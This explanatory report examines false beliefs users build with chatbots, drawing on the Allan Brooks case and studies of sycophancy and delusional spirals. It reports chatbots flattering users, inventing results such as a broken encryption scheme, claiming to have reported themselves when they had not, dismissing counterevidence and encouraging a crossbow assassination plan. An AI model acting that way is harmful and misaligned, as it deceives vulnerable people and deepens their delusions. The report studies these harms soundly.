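# When arguing against a belief formed with a chatbot works, and when it entrenches the belief

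## What a belief built with a chatbot is, and what correcting it means

Some people come to hold a false belief through long conversations with an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT, with the person and the chatbot each supplying part of the reasoning. The belief is often grand, for example that the person has made a scientific breakthrough, awakened a conscious mind inside the machine, or drawn the attention of an intelligence agency. News outlets reported many such cases in 2025, usually under the label "AI psychosis". Friends and relatives are often warned not to argue, because debate will only entrench the belief. Several large experiments on false beliefs suggest that this warning is too strong. To judge it, we need to be clear about what kind of belief this is and what counts as correcting it.

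### The case of Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter outside Toronto, gave his entire chat history to The New York Times, where Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman analyzed it in August 2025. DT Next carries their account as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. On May 6, 2025, after watching a video about pi with his young son, Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number. He remarked that mathematics seemed a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". By midnight it was describing his vague idea that numbers might change over time as revolutionary. Brooks, who had never finished high school, asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT said no and listed people without degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci.

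Over the next three weeks Brooks spent about 300 hours in the conversation. He wrote some 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. He named the chatbot Lawrence, and the theory came to be called "chronoarithmics". When Brooks wanted proof, ChatGPT first wrote real computer programs. When those made little headway, it reported successes that had not happened, including breaking the encryption that protects global payments. Brooks could not read the code. He had doubts and asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him each time.

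ChatGPT urged Brooks to warn people about the encryption break, which would have put the world in danger if it was real. He wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and cryptographers on LinkedIn, and called Canada's cybersecurity center. One expert wrote back, but nothing came of it. ChatGPT told Brooks the silence showed how serious the findings were and that at least one security agency was probably watching him.

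Later reporting describes two episodes relevant to correcting Brooks's belief. According to Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*, Brooks's older brother came to visit, was shocked, and told him to snap out of it. Brooks told ChatGPT about this and said he was now playing the matter down in front of his brother. ChatGPT sent a long reply, including a section on why Brooks did not have delusions of grandeur, and offered to help write a gentler version of the story for his brother. Brooks also tried, unsuccessfully, to check his theory with Google's chatbot, Gemini. Around May 17, he presented it in terms that led Gemini toward the answer he hoped for, and Gemini replied that if the theory held he would be a kind of modern Einstein.

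Brooks began to doubt the belief when the government authorities he had warned did not respond, according to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). Milton gives more weight to a later lack of replies. ChatGPT claimed to have decoded a message from aliens, and Brooks wrote to dozens of researchers who search for such signals, but none answered. On May 24 he went back to Gemini with a more neutral, hypothetical question, and it put the chance that such a discovery was real at close to zero. Gemini was given the whole story at once, without the weeks of build-up. Brooks did not accept its first answer. According to Milton, he spent half an hour passing each chatbot's replies to the other, until ChatGPT conceded that it had all been fiction.

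Afterward, Brooks described shame, embarrassment and suicidal thoughts. He demanded that ChatGPT report itself to OpenAI, the company that makes it, and it repeatedly told him that it had. *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the transcript, found that ChatGPT could not do this. Brooks sued OpenAI that November, and he now helps run a support group for people with similar experiences.

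### Co-built beliefs and their neighbors

This report calls what Brooks had a co-built belief, meaning one that a person and a chatbot developed together over a conversation, each adding claims and reasons. Brooks started with the idea of numbers that change with time, and ChatGPT added the applications, the test results and the explanation for why nobody wrote back.

There is reason to call a belief formed with a chatbot co-built and not simply the user's own, although the person might have reached the same belief alone. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) compares two statistical models of about 390,000 messages from 19 people who had developed delusional ideas while using chatbots. In one model, a delusional message from either side could raise the odds of a delusional message from the other. In the second, the chatbot echoed the person but did not influence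 them in return. The first model fitted the logs far better. However, this evidence comes from the order of events, which an unobserved third cause could also produce, and the 19 people came largely from a support group.

A belief built with a chatbot differs from one that someone merely reads in its answer. If ChatGPT gives the wrong year for a treaty, the reader has contributed nothing to the mistake and has little to lose by looking it up. Brooks had put his own ideas and three weeks of work into chronoarithmics and staked his professional reputation on it, so criticizing the theory also meant criticizing him.

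A belief built with a chatbot also differs from a conspiracy theory that a community shares. Conspiracy believers typically have company, and *Are conspiracy theorists psychotic?*, a literature review, lists connection with an in-group among the things such theories provide. People who assume that their friends share a conspiracy theory can hold it without the usual distress, according to *Assumed shared belief about conspiracy theories in social networks protects paranoid individuals*. A co-built belief may have no following beyond the chatbot. It is also specific to one person, so anyone trying to correct it may have no published fact-checks to draw on. Fact-checkers have written at length about the moon landings, but nobody had written about chronoarithmics. The distinction isn't always clear, though. Several of Brooks's friends got caught up in the excitement, and his best friend told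 him he might be onto something.

The hardest boundary to draw is between a belief built with a chatbot and a clinical delusion. The standard American psychiatric manual defines delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change in response to conflicting evidence, and Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) start from this definition in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. A belief's content alone does not show whether it is a delusion. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* says that one person can hold an idea with ordinary conviction while another holds the same idea with delusional intensity. Clinicians therefore ask how firmly the person holds the belief, how much it occupies their thoughts, whether it stops them functioning, and whether they have other signs of psychosis.

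Brooks's case shows that these questions can have different answers. He was spending more than ten hours a day on the chat and skipping meals, which counts toward a disorder. But he kept doubting, and he gave the belief up the same day he got a straight answer, which counts against a fixed delusion. The professionals disagreed. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the transcript for the Times, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. The therapist who treated him afterward did not consider him psychotic or clinically delusional. *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs* discusses what psychiatry calls "delusion-like beliefs", which fall short of the criteria for delusions but which a clinician could easily mistake for them. Some beliefs built with a chatbot are surely full delusions. Others are mistakes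 inflated by a lonely and flattering exchange, and evidence about one group may not apply to the other. For the same reason, "delusional spiral", the usual name for a long exchange in which user and chatbot raise each other's commitment to an outlandish belief, describes the exchange and is not a diagnosis.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and validate the user whether or not this is warranted. Researchers mostly use the word to describe a pattern in the text a model produces, without the motive it implies in everyday English. The pattern arises partly because companies train models on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly.

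Sycophancy covers several behaviors. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and distinguished sycophancy toward a person's claims from sycophancy toward the person, and open forms of each from subtle ones. Brooks encountered most of these forms. ChatGPT openly endorsed a false claim when it told him "The work is sound", and flattered him by comparing him to Leonardo. Sycophancy toward a claim can also be subtle, as when ChatGPT drafted Brooks's letters to the security agencies without challenging the bad premise behind them. Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, 94 percent of whom agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, though they differed considerably over which behaviors count as sycophancy. Most of the research measures open agreement with factual errors, so a chatbot can do well on such a test and still respond poorly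 to someone in Brooks's position.

Adler ran OpenAI's own safety classifiers on one of Brooks's conversations, which had more than 200 messages. Milton reports that they found unwavering agreement in 86 percent of the chatbot's messages and praise for Brooks's uniqueness in 91 percent. This result does not seem to be an outlier. In the logs of 19 users that Moore and colleagues analyzed, more than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages showed markers of sycophancy.

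### What is known of other cases

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest collection of individual cases. The team, based mainly at King's College London, analyzed 185 reports that people had submitted between August 2025 and February 2026 through the website of the Human Line Project, the support organization Brooks works with. Ninety-five came from the affected people and 90 from relatives, partners and friends. Clinicians coded 102 reports as describing delusional beliefs, most often grandiose ones, and found that the chatbot had validated the beliefs in about half of those 102. The coders agreed only moderately, which is unsurprising given that the accounts were short and written after the fact.

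Among the 64 reports that gave a length of chatbot use, the median was 12 months. This should not be read as how long people had held the belief, since the median length of symptoms was four months. Social isolation appears in 57 percent of reports and relationship breakdown in 33 percent. Only eight reports, all first-hand, mention recovery.

The eight reports out of 185 that mention recovery do not give a recovery rate. Respondents chose to come forward because they believed a chatbot had harmed them or someone close to them, so the sample cannot be used to estimate prevalence. Nobody verified the stories or followed people up. A report that does not mention recovery may come from someone who was still in the episode or who recovered a month later. The coding scheme also has no category for whether a relative had argued with the person, so the reports cannot show whether arguing helped.

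*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Roughly one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent) showed severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, meaning that Claude had confirmed a delusional belief or supplied invented information. In roughly one in 2,100 (0.048 percent), there were signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. Sharma and colleagues think the second figure is probably too low, because people can take on a false belief without saying so in the chat.

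These numbers count conversations, not people, and they cover more than co-built beliefs. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. But in a familiar pattern, Claude validated what users already believed far more often than it made things up, users built on the validation, and in most of the groups of conversations the distortion grew as the conversation continued. Most users who had adopted a distorted belief were still expressing it when the conversation ended. Michigan Public reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of mania or psychosis, but that estimate covers symptoms, not beliefs. No one knows how many people hold a co-built belief.

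### Five things a correction can do

A correction is any attempt to lower someone's confidence in a false belief, by argument or otherwise. Brooks's brother made one. When people say that a correction "backfired", they can mean several different things.

In an invented example, Marta, a retired surveyor, has spent two months with a chatbot working out a formula to predict earthquakes to the day. At lunch her son Tom asks how sure she is of it, and she says 80 percent. He spends forty minutes explaining that she fitted the formula to old earthquakes and that it has missed the last two. Marta replies that he has not read the work, that the misses fall within the margin of error, and that she would like to do the dishes. Tom tells his wife on the drive home that the argument backfired.

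| Outcome | Marta a week later | How Tom could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Belief falls | 65 percent sure, though she would never have admitted it at lunch | Ask her again for a number |
| Belief is unchanged | Still 80 percent; she had heard it all before | Ask her again for a number |
| Belief rises | 90 percent; answering Tom's objections made her case look stronger to her | Ask again, and find out whether she was already growing surer before lunch |
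| Trust in the critic falls | Still 80 percent, but she has decided that Tom is jealous | Ask whose opinion she would accept |
| She breaks off contact | Unknown; she does not pick up the phone | He cannot, except through someone else |

Tom's remark fits any of the last four rows, and the lunch would have looked the same with the outcome in the first row. Only the third row is a backfire effect as researchers test it, meaning that belief rises after a correction, compared with either its earlier level or the level in a similar group that received no correction. The fourth is source discounting, where a person trusts a critic less because the critic disagrees. These outcomes can also occur together, so Marta's confidence might drop to 65 percent and she might still stop calling Tom.

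The choice of comparison matters more than usual for co-built beliefs, because the belief may already be growing on its own. Suppose Marta's confidence was rising ten points a week from her evenings with the chatbot. If she is at 85 percent the Sunday after lunch, Tom will conclude that he made things worse, when without him she would have been at 90. Brooks's enthusiasm kept growing after his brother's visit, but it had been growing for nearly two weeks before it, so the timing alone doesn't show that the visit caused the later growth. The record does show that Brooks took ChatGPT's side and became less candid with his brother.

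Entrenchment is the wider outcome in which a belief becomes harder to revise after a challenge, whether or not confidence rises. Marta could stay at 80 percent confidence but, with the chatbot's help, prepare an answer to each of Tom's points. A survey that week would find no backfire effect, even though the next critic would have a harder time persuading her. Her confidence could also rise to 90 percent in defiance on Sunday night and fall back by the end of the month, which would be a backfire effect without entrenchment. Detecting entrenchment requires challenging the belief a second time, or at least waiting and asking again, so a study that measures confidence only once, straight after the argument, can't detect it.

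These distinctions change what Tom should do next. If Marta's confidence has not moved, he may need better evidence, perhaps a forecast written down in advance that she agrees to be judged by. If she has stopped trusting him, the same evidence might persuade her if it came from a seismologist or an old colleague. If she has stopped answering the phone, even a good argument can't help until she answers.

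## How a user and a chatbot build a belief together

Marta's confidence in her earthquake formula took two months to reach 80 percent. When she started, neither she nor the chatbot really had a view about predicting earthquakes.

Suppose that on the first evening Marta mentions that two big earthquakes she remembers both came within days of a full moon. The chatbot calls this perceptive. It adds, correctly, that seismologists study whether tides put stress on faults, and suggests that a surveyor's feel for ground movement might bring something new to the question. Then it offers to turn the idea into a formula. The next evening she asks how to improve "my tidal formula", not whether the moon matters. Because she takes the formula as given, the chatbot does too, and fits it to a list of past earthquakes. The fit is excellent, as it would be for almost any formula with enough adjustable terms.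 On the third evening she writes that the formula has passed its first test.

Each evening Marta offers a guess, the chatbot affirms it and adds something, and she returns with a more confident version that includes the addition. The chatbot's replies change too, because it bases each one on the conversation so far, and by the third week that conversation contains many pages written as if the formula works. Allan Brooks's theory of changing numbers grew in much the same way.

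### A model in which a perfect reasoner spirals

It is tempting to think that only a careless thinker would fall for this. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested that idea by simulating a user who makes no mistakes of reasoning. An ideal Bayesian revises her confidence after each piece of evidence exactly as probability theory prescribes. The simulated user wonders about a single yes-or-no question, for instance whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts at 50-50. In the simulation the true answer is that they are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

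1. The user voices an opinion, which the simulation draws at random according to her current confidence. If she is 70 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70 percent chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts that bear on the question. Each has a 3 in 5 chance of pointing toward the truth and a 2 in 5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot replies. With probability π it is sycophantic, and makes whichever claim about the facts would most raise her confidence in the opinion she has just voiced, whether or not the claim is true. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it honestly.
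4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

In the fourth step, the user updates her belief by Bayes' rule. Her new belief in a hypothesis is proportional to her old belief multiplied by the probability of getting the chatbot's reply if the hypothesis were true. That probability depends on how she thinks the chatbot chooses its replies. Chandra and colleagues begin with a naive user, who assumes that it always picks a fact at random and reports it honestly. Under that assumption, a fact that suggests danger is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe (3/5 divided by 2/5), so it multiplies her odds of danger by 1.5. A fact that suggests safety divides them by 1.5. One reply suggesting danger takes her from 50 to 60 percent, and a second takes her to 69. Once she has received twelve more replies suggesting danger than safety, she is over 99 percent sure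 of something false, which Chandra and colleagues call a "catastrophic" spiral.

At 60 percent, she is more likely to voice the false opinion than the true one. A sycophantic chatbot is then more likely to validate the false one, which makes her even more likely to voice it again. The simulated chatbot has no goal of convincing her of anything, and the same feedback loop can just as well make her confident in the truth.

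Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each at every level of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. Catastrophic spirals almost never happened with an honest chatbot. They became more common as π rose, with a statistically significant increase already at 0.1. At π = 1, the replies carry no information about the world, and half of the simulated users became convinced of the falsehood. The team also simulated a chatbot that made up claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic one at every level, so the feedback adds to the harm done by fabrication. As a rough guide to real systems, they cite a measurement that puts current models at 50 to 70 percent.

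In a second set of simulations, the chatbot could choose which true fact to mention but could not invent one. Spirals became rarer, but they still increased with π. Any one fact has a 40 percent chance of pointing toward danger, but the chance that at least one of two does is 64 percent. A fully sycophantic chatbot will pass that fact on whenever the user has just voiced the false opinion, and she gives it full weight because she takes it for a random draw. With such a chatbot, the conversation tends to move her toward the falsehood once she is more than 50 percent sure of it if the chatbot can lie, or more than about 71 percent sure if it can't. Fewer users get that far, but an unlucky run of early facts is enough to take some of them there, even if the facts are all true, like those Marta's chatbot gave her about the tides.

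The other remedy is to warn the user. In the model, a warned user estimates both the answer to her question and how sycophantic the chatbot is. She can detect sycophancy because the replies keep following her opinions. When π is high, she notices quickly, stops learning from the chatbot and stays near 50-50. When π is between 0.1 and 0.5, many replies are informative, so it is rational for her to keep learning from them, but some sycophantic replies also influence her. She spirals much less often than a naive user, but more often than she would with an honest chatbot.

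Combining the two remedies does not close the gap. Surprisingly, in the model, a truthful sycophant is more dangerous to a warned user than one that lies, probably because selected facts are harder to detect statistically than invented ones. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a known result in economics, in which a prosecutor who chooses what to investigate can raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing.

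The model leaves out pride, loneliness and lack of sleep, so it shows that a spiral can happen without them, but not that they don't matter in real cases. It also assumes that the chatbot is the user's only source of information, which is a large assumption because a critic would bring information from outside the chat. Even so, the update rule suggests why one good argument may achieve little with a reasonable person. A naive user who has just crossed the 99 percent line has, as far as she can tell, seen twelve more facts for her belief than against it. One contrary fact of the same weight lowers her confidence from 99.2 percent to 98.9. Tom would see no change and might well blame stubbornness.

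### What the chat logs show

Real spirals do include the step in which the chatbot elaborates. Moore and colleagues analyzed 19 logs containing 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations. After reading the logs, they wrote 28 codes for things a message might do, such as ascribing grand significance to the user, claiming that the chatbot is sentient, or expressing suicidal thoughts. Google's language model Gemini then applied the codes to every message, using the three preceding messages as context.

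The chatbots affirmed or encouraged the user in about 65 percent of their messages, and in about 37 percent they described the user or the conversation as having grand significance. Users endorsed a delusional idea in roughly 15 percent of their messages, and the chatbots in 29 percent of theirs. Moore and colleagues often saw a chatbot rephrase and extend what the user had said, then tell them how unusual the idea was and how much it could lead to. Nine of the 19 logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine involved AI sentience.

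These rates are probably somewhat high. When human raters checked 560 messages, Gemini's codes matched the majority's on 78 percent, and nearly all of its errors were codes applied where they did not belong. Moore and colleagues also left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so the study has no comparison with ordinary long conversations. Chatbots may be just as affirming with people who come to no harm.

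In discussions about whether AI was becoming sentient, one of the 19 users showed the chatbot articles and accounts from their own contacts that counted against the idea. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having found "something they have worked very hard to suppress".

It is unclear how often this happens. Gemini flagged just under 3 percent of chatbot messages as dismissing counterevidence, and 16 of the 19 logs had at least five flagged messages. But human raters checked 20 messages sampled to test this code, and a majority never agreed that a message dismissed counterevidence, so the percentage deserves little weight. The single case is better evidence because the researchers read the logs themselves, though it doesn't show how the user's confidence changed.

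### Which side keeps the belief going

Counting messages cannot show who influences whom. Mehta and colleagues compared models, and the comparison pointed to influence in both directions. They also estimated how strong each influence was and how long it lasted. In their model, each delusional message makes the messages that follow more likely to be delusional. This effect fades by half over a fixed number of turns, and if another delusional message arrives before it has faded, the two effects add up.

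There are four routes for such a push, because each side can influence the other and also its own later messages. For a message from the user, the model reads:

log-odds of a delusional message = user's baseline + push from the chatbot's earlier messages + push from the user's own earlier messages

The equation for the chatbot has the same form. A push of 1 on this scale multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7.

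| Route | Strength | Half-life, in turns | Average accumulated push |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user has a very strong effect on the chatbot, but most of that effect fades within two turns. The chatbot's effect on the user is weaker at first but lasts longer. The chatbot's effect on itself is by far the largest sustained influence. In about a quarter of the chatbots' messages, what the chatbot had already written raised the odds of another delusional message more than sevenfold. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the person has stopped pushing.

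Public discussion mostly blames sycophancy for these spirals. In this analysis, a chatbot's consistency with its own earlier output matters more, although the two are hard to separate because much of that output was sycophantic. If the result is right, Tom could win the argument at lunch and Marta could still reopen the same conversation that evening, with its two months of text written as if the formula works. We can only guess what would happen next. Mehta and colleagues modeled only messages that endorse delusions, leaving out those in which a chatbot refused or corrected one. Their labels record what people wrote, which may differ from what those people believed.

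Lucy Osler, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, goes further and argues in *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) that a delusion can itself be distributed across a person and a chatbot that both sustain it. She draws on the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking can take place across tools and other people as well as in the brain. The standard example is Otto, an imaginary man with Alzheimer's disease who looks up in a notebook what other people would remember. On this view, the notebook is part of Otto's memory.

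Osler's main case is Jaswant Singh Chail, who climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. For weeks he had discussed the plan with Sarai, a companion chatbot on the app Replika. When he told it that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. When he thought of acting early, it told him the plan was still viable. Osler points out that Sarai stored and developed his plans, as a notebook might, but also responded like another person who shared his view of things. A friend could have agreed with him too, but might also have looked alarmed. People rely on others to confirm what is real, as when someone asks their partner whether they also hear a ringing. Osler thinks a chatbot can supply this confirmation even to a user who knows it isn't a person.

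The evidence does not require this view. Clinicians judged that Chail had psychosis, with hallucinations as well as delusions, and one could simply say that he was ill and a chatbot encouraged him. Mehta's results fit either description. The practical implication is much the same either way: a relative who argues with the person reaches only one of the two parties that keep the belief going.

### What the user's own work adds

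What the user says in the conversation may also make the belief stick, because people tend to be convinced by arguments they have produced themselves. Psychologists call this self-persuasion. In an early experiment, reported in *The Influence of Role Playing on Opinion Change*, Janis and King (1954) had students give a short talk for an assigned position while others listened. On two of the three topics, the speakers moved further toward the position than the listeners did.

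Later experiments looked at what happens when the evidence for a belief disappears. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception*, asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. They told some students that they had got 24 out of 25 right and others that they had got only 10. The experimenters then explained that the scores had nothing to do with performance. Students given the high score still rated their own ability higher than students given the low one. In a second experiment, the experimenters also told some students how false impressions can outlast the evidence for them. This generally removed the students' mistaken view of their own ability.

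*Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) examined the role of a person's own reasoning. Participants read two case histories of firefighters, one successful and one not. In some pairs the successful firefighter was the risk-taker, and in others he was the cautious one. The experimenters later told participants that the cases were invented. Both groups still tended to believe the relationship their cases had suggested, and the effect was stronger in people who had written an explanation of why it should hold. One plausible reason is that the explanation no longer depended on the cases. For example, someone who had reasoned that bold people act faster in a fire would still have that reason to think risk-takers make better firefighters after learning that the cases were invented.

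Marta has been writing explanations for two months, so if Tom shows her that the list of earthquakes behind her formula contained errors, she still has her explanation of how tides load a fault. However, applying these experiments to chatbots is an inference. The firefighter beliefs took minutes to form, and no one had staked anything on them. It is also unclear how much of a co-built belief is the user's own work. ChatGPT wrote more than ten times as many words as Brooks did. If people hold on mainly to the reasons they produce themselves, a theory that the chatbot largely wrote could be easier to give up than one worked out alone. It could be harder, though, because the chatbot supplies more explanations than one person could think of, and the user may come to see them as their own.

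### Do sycophantic chatbots make people more certain?

Inducing a delusional spiral on purpose would settle this question but would be unethical, so researchers have instead given ordinary people short conversations with chatbots that varied in how sycophantic they were. The results depend heavily on what the sycophantic chatbot is compared with.

The experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) comes closest to the situation in Chandra's model. In it, 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule with the help of an AI agent. The task is based on a classic experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which people try to work out the rule behind a sequence of numbers and tend to test only examples that fit their first guess. An unmodified chatbot made participants more confident but less likely to find the rule. It could do this without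 lying, because examples that fit a wrong guess can still be genuine.

Certainty also rose in experiments on personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives in an eight-turn chat. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25 percent more "in the right" than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one, and they were about 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair things. The gaps were larger in two further experiments, with 1,605 people, who imagined themselves in someone else's dispute and read a single reply. Telling participants that the reply came from a human or an AI made no significant difference. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the effect arose partly because the sycophantic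 replies mentioned the other person, and that person's point of view, less often.

In the imagined disputes, the non-sycophantic reply sided with the people who had judged the user to be in the wrong, so the gap might come from flattery raising people's confidence, criticism lowering it, or both. If criticism does lower confidence, that would be encouraging for anyone hoping to correct a belief.

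Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann, two economists who later reviewed the results, note that standard models had no effect on attitudes, and that only models explicitly told to flatter or oppose the user sometimes shifted them. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, Rathje and colleagues concluded that people's liking for sycophantic chatbots, and their failure to notice the sycophancy, could create AI "echo chambers".

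An experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) is the strongest evidence against the idea that sycophancy generally drives people toward extremes. The 1,500 participants made decisions from a pool of 30 tasks, including investing, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. Some then chatted with an AI before deciding, and a control group did not. The standard chatbot was clearly sycophantic, offering 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those in the control group. Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82 percent had expected the gap to widen.

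When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more sycophantic, it brought people's views together less, but left them no further apart than having no chat. Their explanation is that users expect some flattery and discount it, while still picking up the useful facts and objections the chatbot mentions. This resembles the better outcomes for Chandra's warned user. Consistent with this explanation, people who used AI at least weekly moved away from their initial leaning more than less frequent users did.

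So a sycophantic chatbot does not reliably inflate whatever view a person brings to it. But building a belief with a chatbot differs from these tasks in ways that could matter. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had no theory of their own to defend, and the chatbot could draw on relevant knowledge about investing or probability. For a theory that exists only in one conversation, such as Brooks's, the chatbot has much less independent knowledge to draw on. The participants also had only one short chat per decision, while the loop needs many rounds. Still, the experiment makes it hard to argue that sycophancy alone explains the spirals.

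### What happens to other people's opinions

Friends and relatives are the usual check on a strange idea, so it matters whether time with a flattering chatbot makes them seem less worth talking to. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments on this question with 3,075 people. In one, 592 participants discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic chatbot or a neutral one, which laid out several perspectives without taking sides. They then thought about raising the same problem with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand, and were more inclined to feel they had already talked about the problem enough. Both differences were small.

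A longer experiment followed 1,364 people for three weeks, and those who had a chatbot talked with it every other day. By the end, the sycophantic group was nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They seemed to be less satisfied because they compared the people in their lives with a chatbot that made them feel almost as well understood. In another experiment, 55 percent of participants chose a sycophantic chatbot over a neutral one and a challenging one.

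The same experiments are evidence against some of the more alarming accounts. The sycophantic group did not spend less time with other people. They were more certain of their views than people whose chatbot challenged them, but no more certain than the neutral group. They also did not rate themselves further above the average person, although PsyPost's headline attributes that effect to such chatbots. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a sycophantic chatbot did not make users blame the other side in a conflict more than a neutral one did. This makes it more likely that the critical replies caused part of the gap Cheng and colleagues measured.

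Three weeks of discussing everyday problems with a chatbot is still mild exposure. The chatbots in the long experiment kept no memory between conversations, whereas Marta's has a memory of every evening she has spent on the formula. When Tom raises his objections at lunch, he is competing with a chatbot to which she has never had to explain the basics.

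## How an argument can leave such a belief stronger

Suppose Tom tries again a month later, this time with a printout of the earthquakes Marta's formula missed. She is now 90 percent sure of the formula. Psychologists and philosophers have proposed several ways a conversation like this could leave her belief intact or even strengthen it. Some depend on pride or irritation, but others would work on a perfectly reasonable person.

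### Trusting the critic less

When Tom rejects the formula, Marta learns something about both the formula and Tom. Source discounting happens when she lowers her trust in Tom instead of her confidence in the formula.

Suppose Marta thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Tom is a competent and fair critic. She expects a fair critic to reject 5 percent of true theories and 95 percent of false ones. She expects an unfair critic, who might be ignorant or jealous, to reject 90 percent of theories whether they are true or not. The formula may be true or false, and Tom may be fair or unfair, which gives four possibilities. Marta multiplies the probability of each by the chance that Tom would then reject the formula, and divides each product by their total, 44.4 percent.

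| Possibility | Before | Chance of rejection | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula true, Tom fair | 54% | 5% | 2.7% | 6% |
| Formula true, Tom unfair | 36% | 90% | 32.4% | 73% |
| Formula false, Tom fair | 6% | 95% | 5.7% | 13% |
| Formula false, Tom unfair | 4% | 90% | 3.6% | 8% |

Marta's belief in the formula falls from 90 to 79 percent, while her trust in Tom falls from 60 to 19 percent. She is reasoning correctly. She was nearly sure of the formula, so the most likely explanation for Tom's rejection of it was that he is a poor judge.

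If Tom rejects the formula again the next Sunday, her belief drops only to 77 percent, and a third attempt lowers it by less than one more point. If the second rejection comes instead from a seismologist who has no connection with Tom, and whom she trusts as much as she first trusted him, her belief falls to 61 percent. Another such critic would bring it down to 40. But the later critics add little if she doesn't regard them as independent, for example because she decides that they all belong to the same establishment.

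People seem to reason somewhat like this. Gershman (2018) describes an experiment in *How to never be wrong* in which players chose between two mines in search of gold. Some players knew that a bandit sometimes replaced a mine's contents with rocks, and others knew that a tycoon sometimes replaced them with gold. Players learned less from finding rocks when the bandit might have put them there. Gershman also cites research finding that people revise a stereotype more when the contrary evidence is spread across many individuals than when it all comes from a few.

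Source discounting can make further argument nearly useless, but it doesn't produce a backfire effect. If Marta didn't trust Tom at all, and thought unfair critics were as likely to reject a true theory as a false one, she would learn nothing from his rejection and would stay at 90 percent.

### Explaining the evidence away

Tom's printout is harder to dismiss than his opinion, because Marta can check the dates herself. She can still protect the formula by giving up some other assumption. Philosophers of science call such assumptions auxiliary hypotheses, and changing them is often good science. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, the astronomers Le Verrier and Adams kept Newton's theory of gravity and proposed an unseen planet, which turned out to be Neptune. But Le Verrier later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another planet, Vulcan, which does not exist.

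Gershman uses a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens to show how much a failed prediction should hurt. Suppose Marta's formula predicted an earthquake on a Tuesday and none came. The prediction depended on the formula and on a side-assumption, for instance that her tide data were accurate. The failure shows that at least one of them is wrong. If *a* is how sure she is of the tide data, supposing the formula is true, then:

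new belief = old belief × (1 − *a*) / (1 − *a* × old belief)

If Marta is 95 percent sure of the tide data, her belief in the formula falls from 90 to 31 percent. If she is only 50 percent sure of the data, it falls to 82 percent, because she attributes most of the failure to the data. The fraction can never exceed 1, so in this model a failed prediction cannot raise her belief in the formula. Gershman points out that a new side-assumption helps save the formula only if it has some plausibility of its own.

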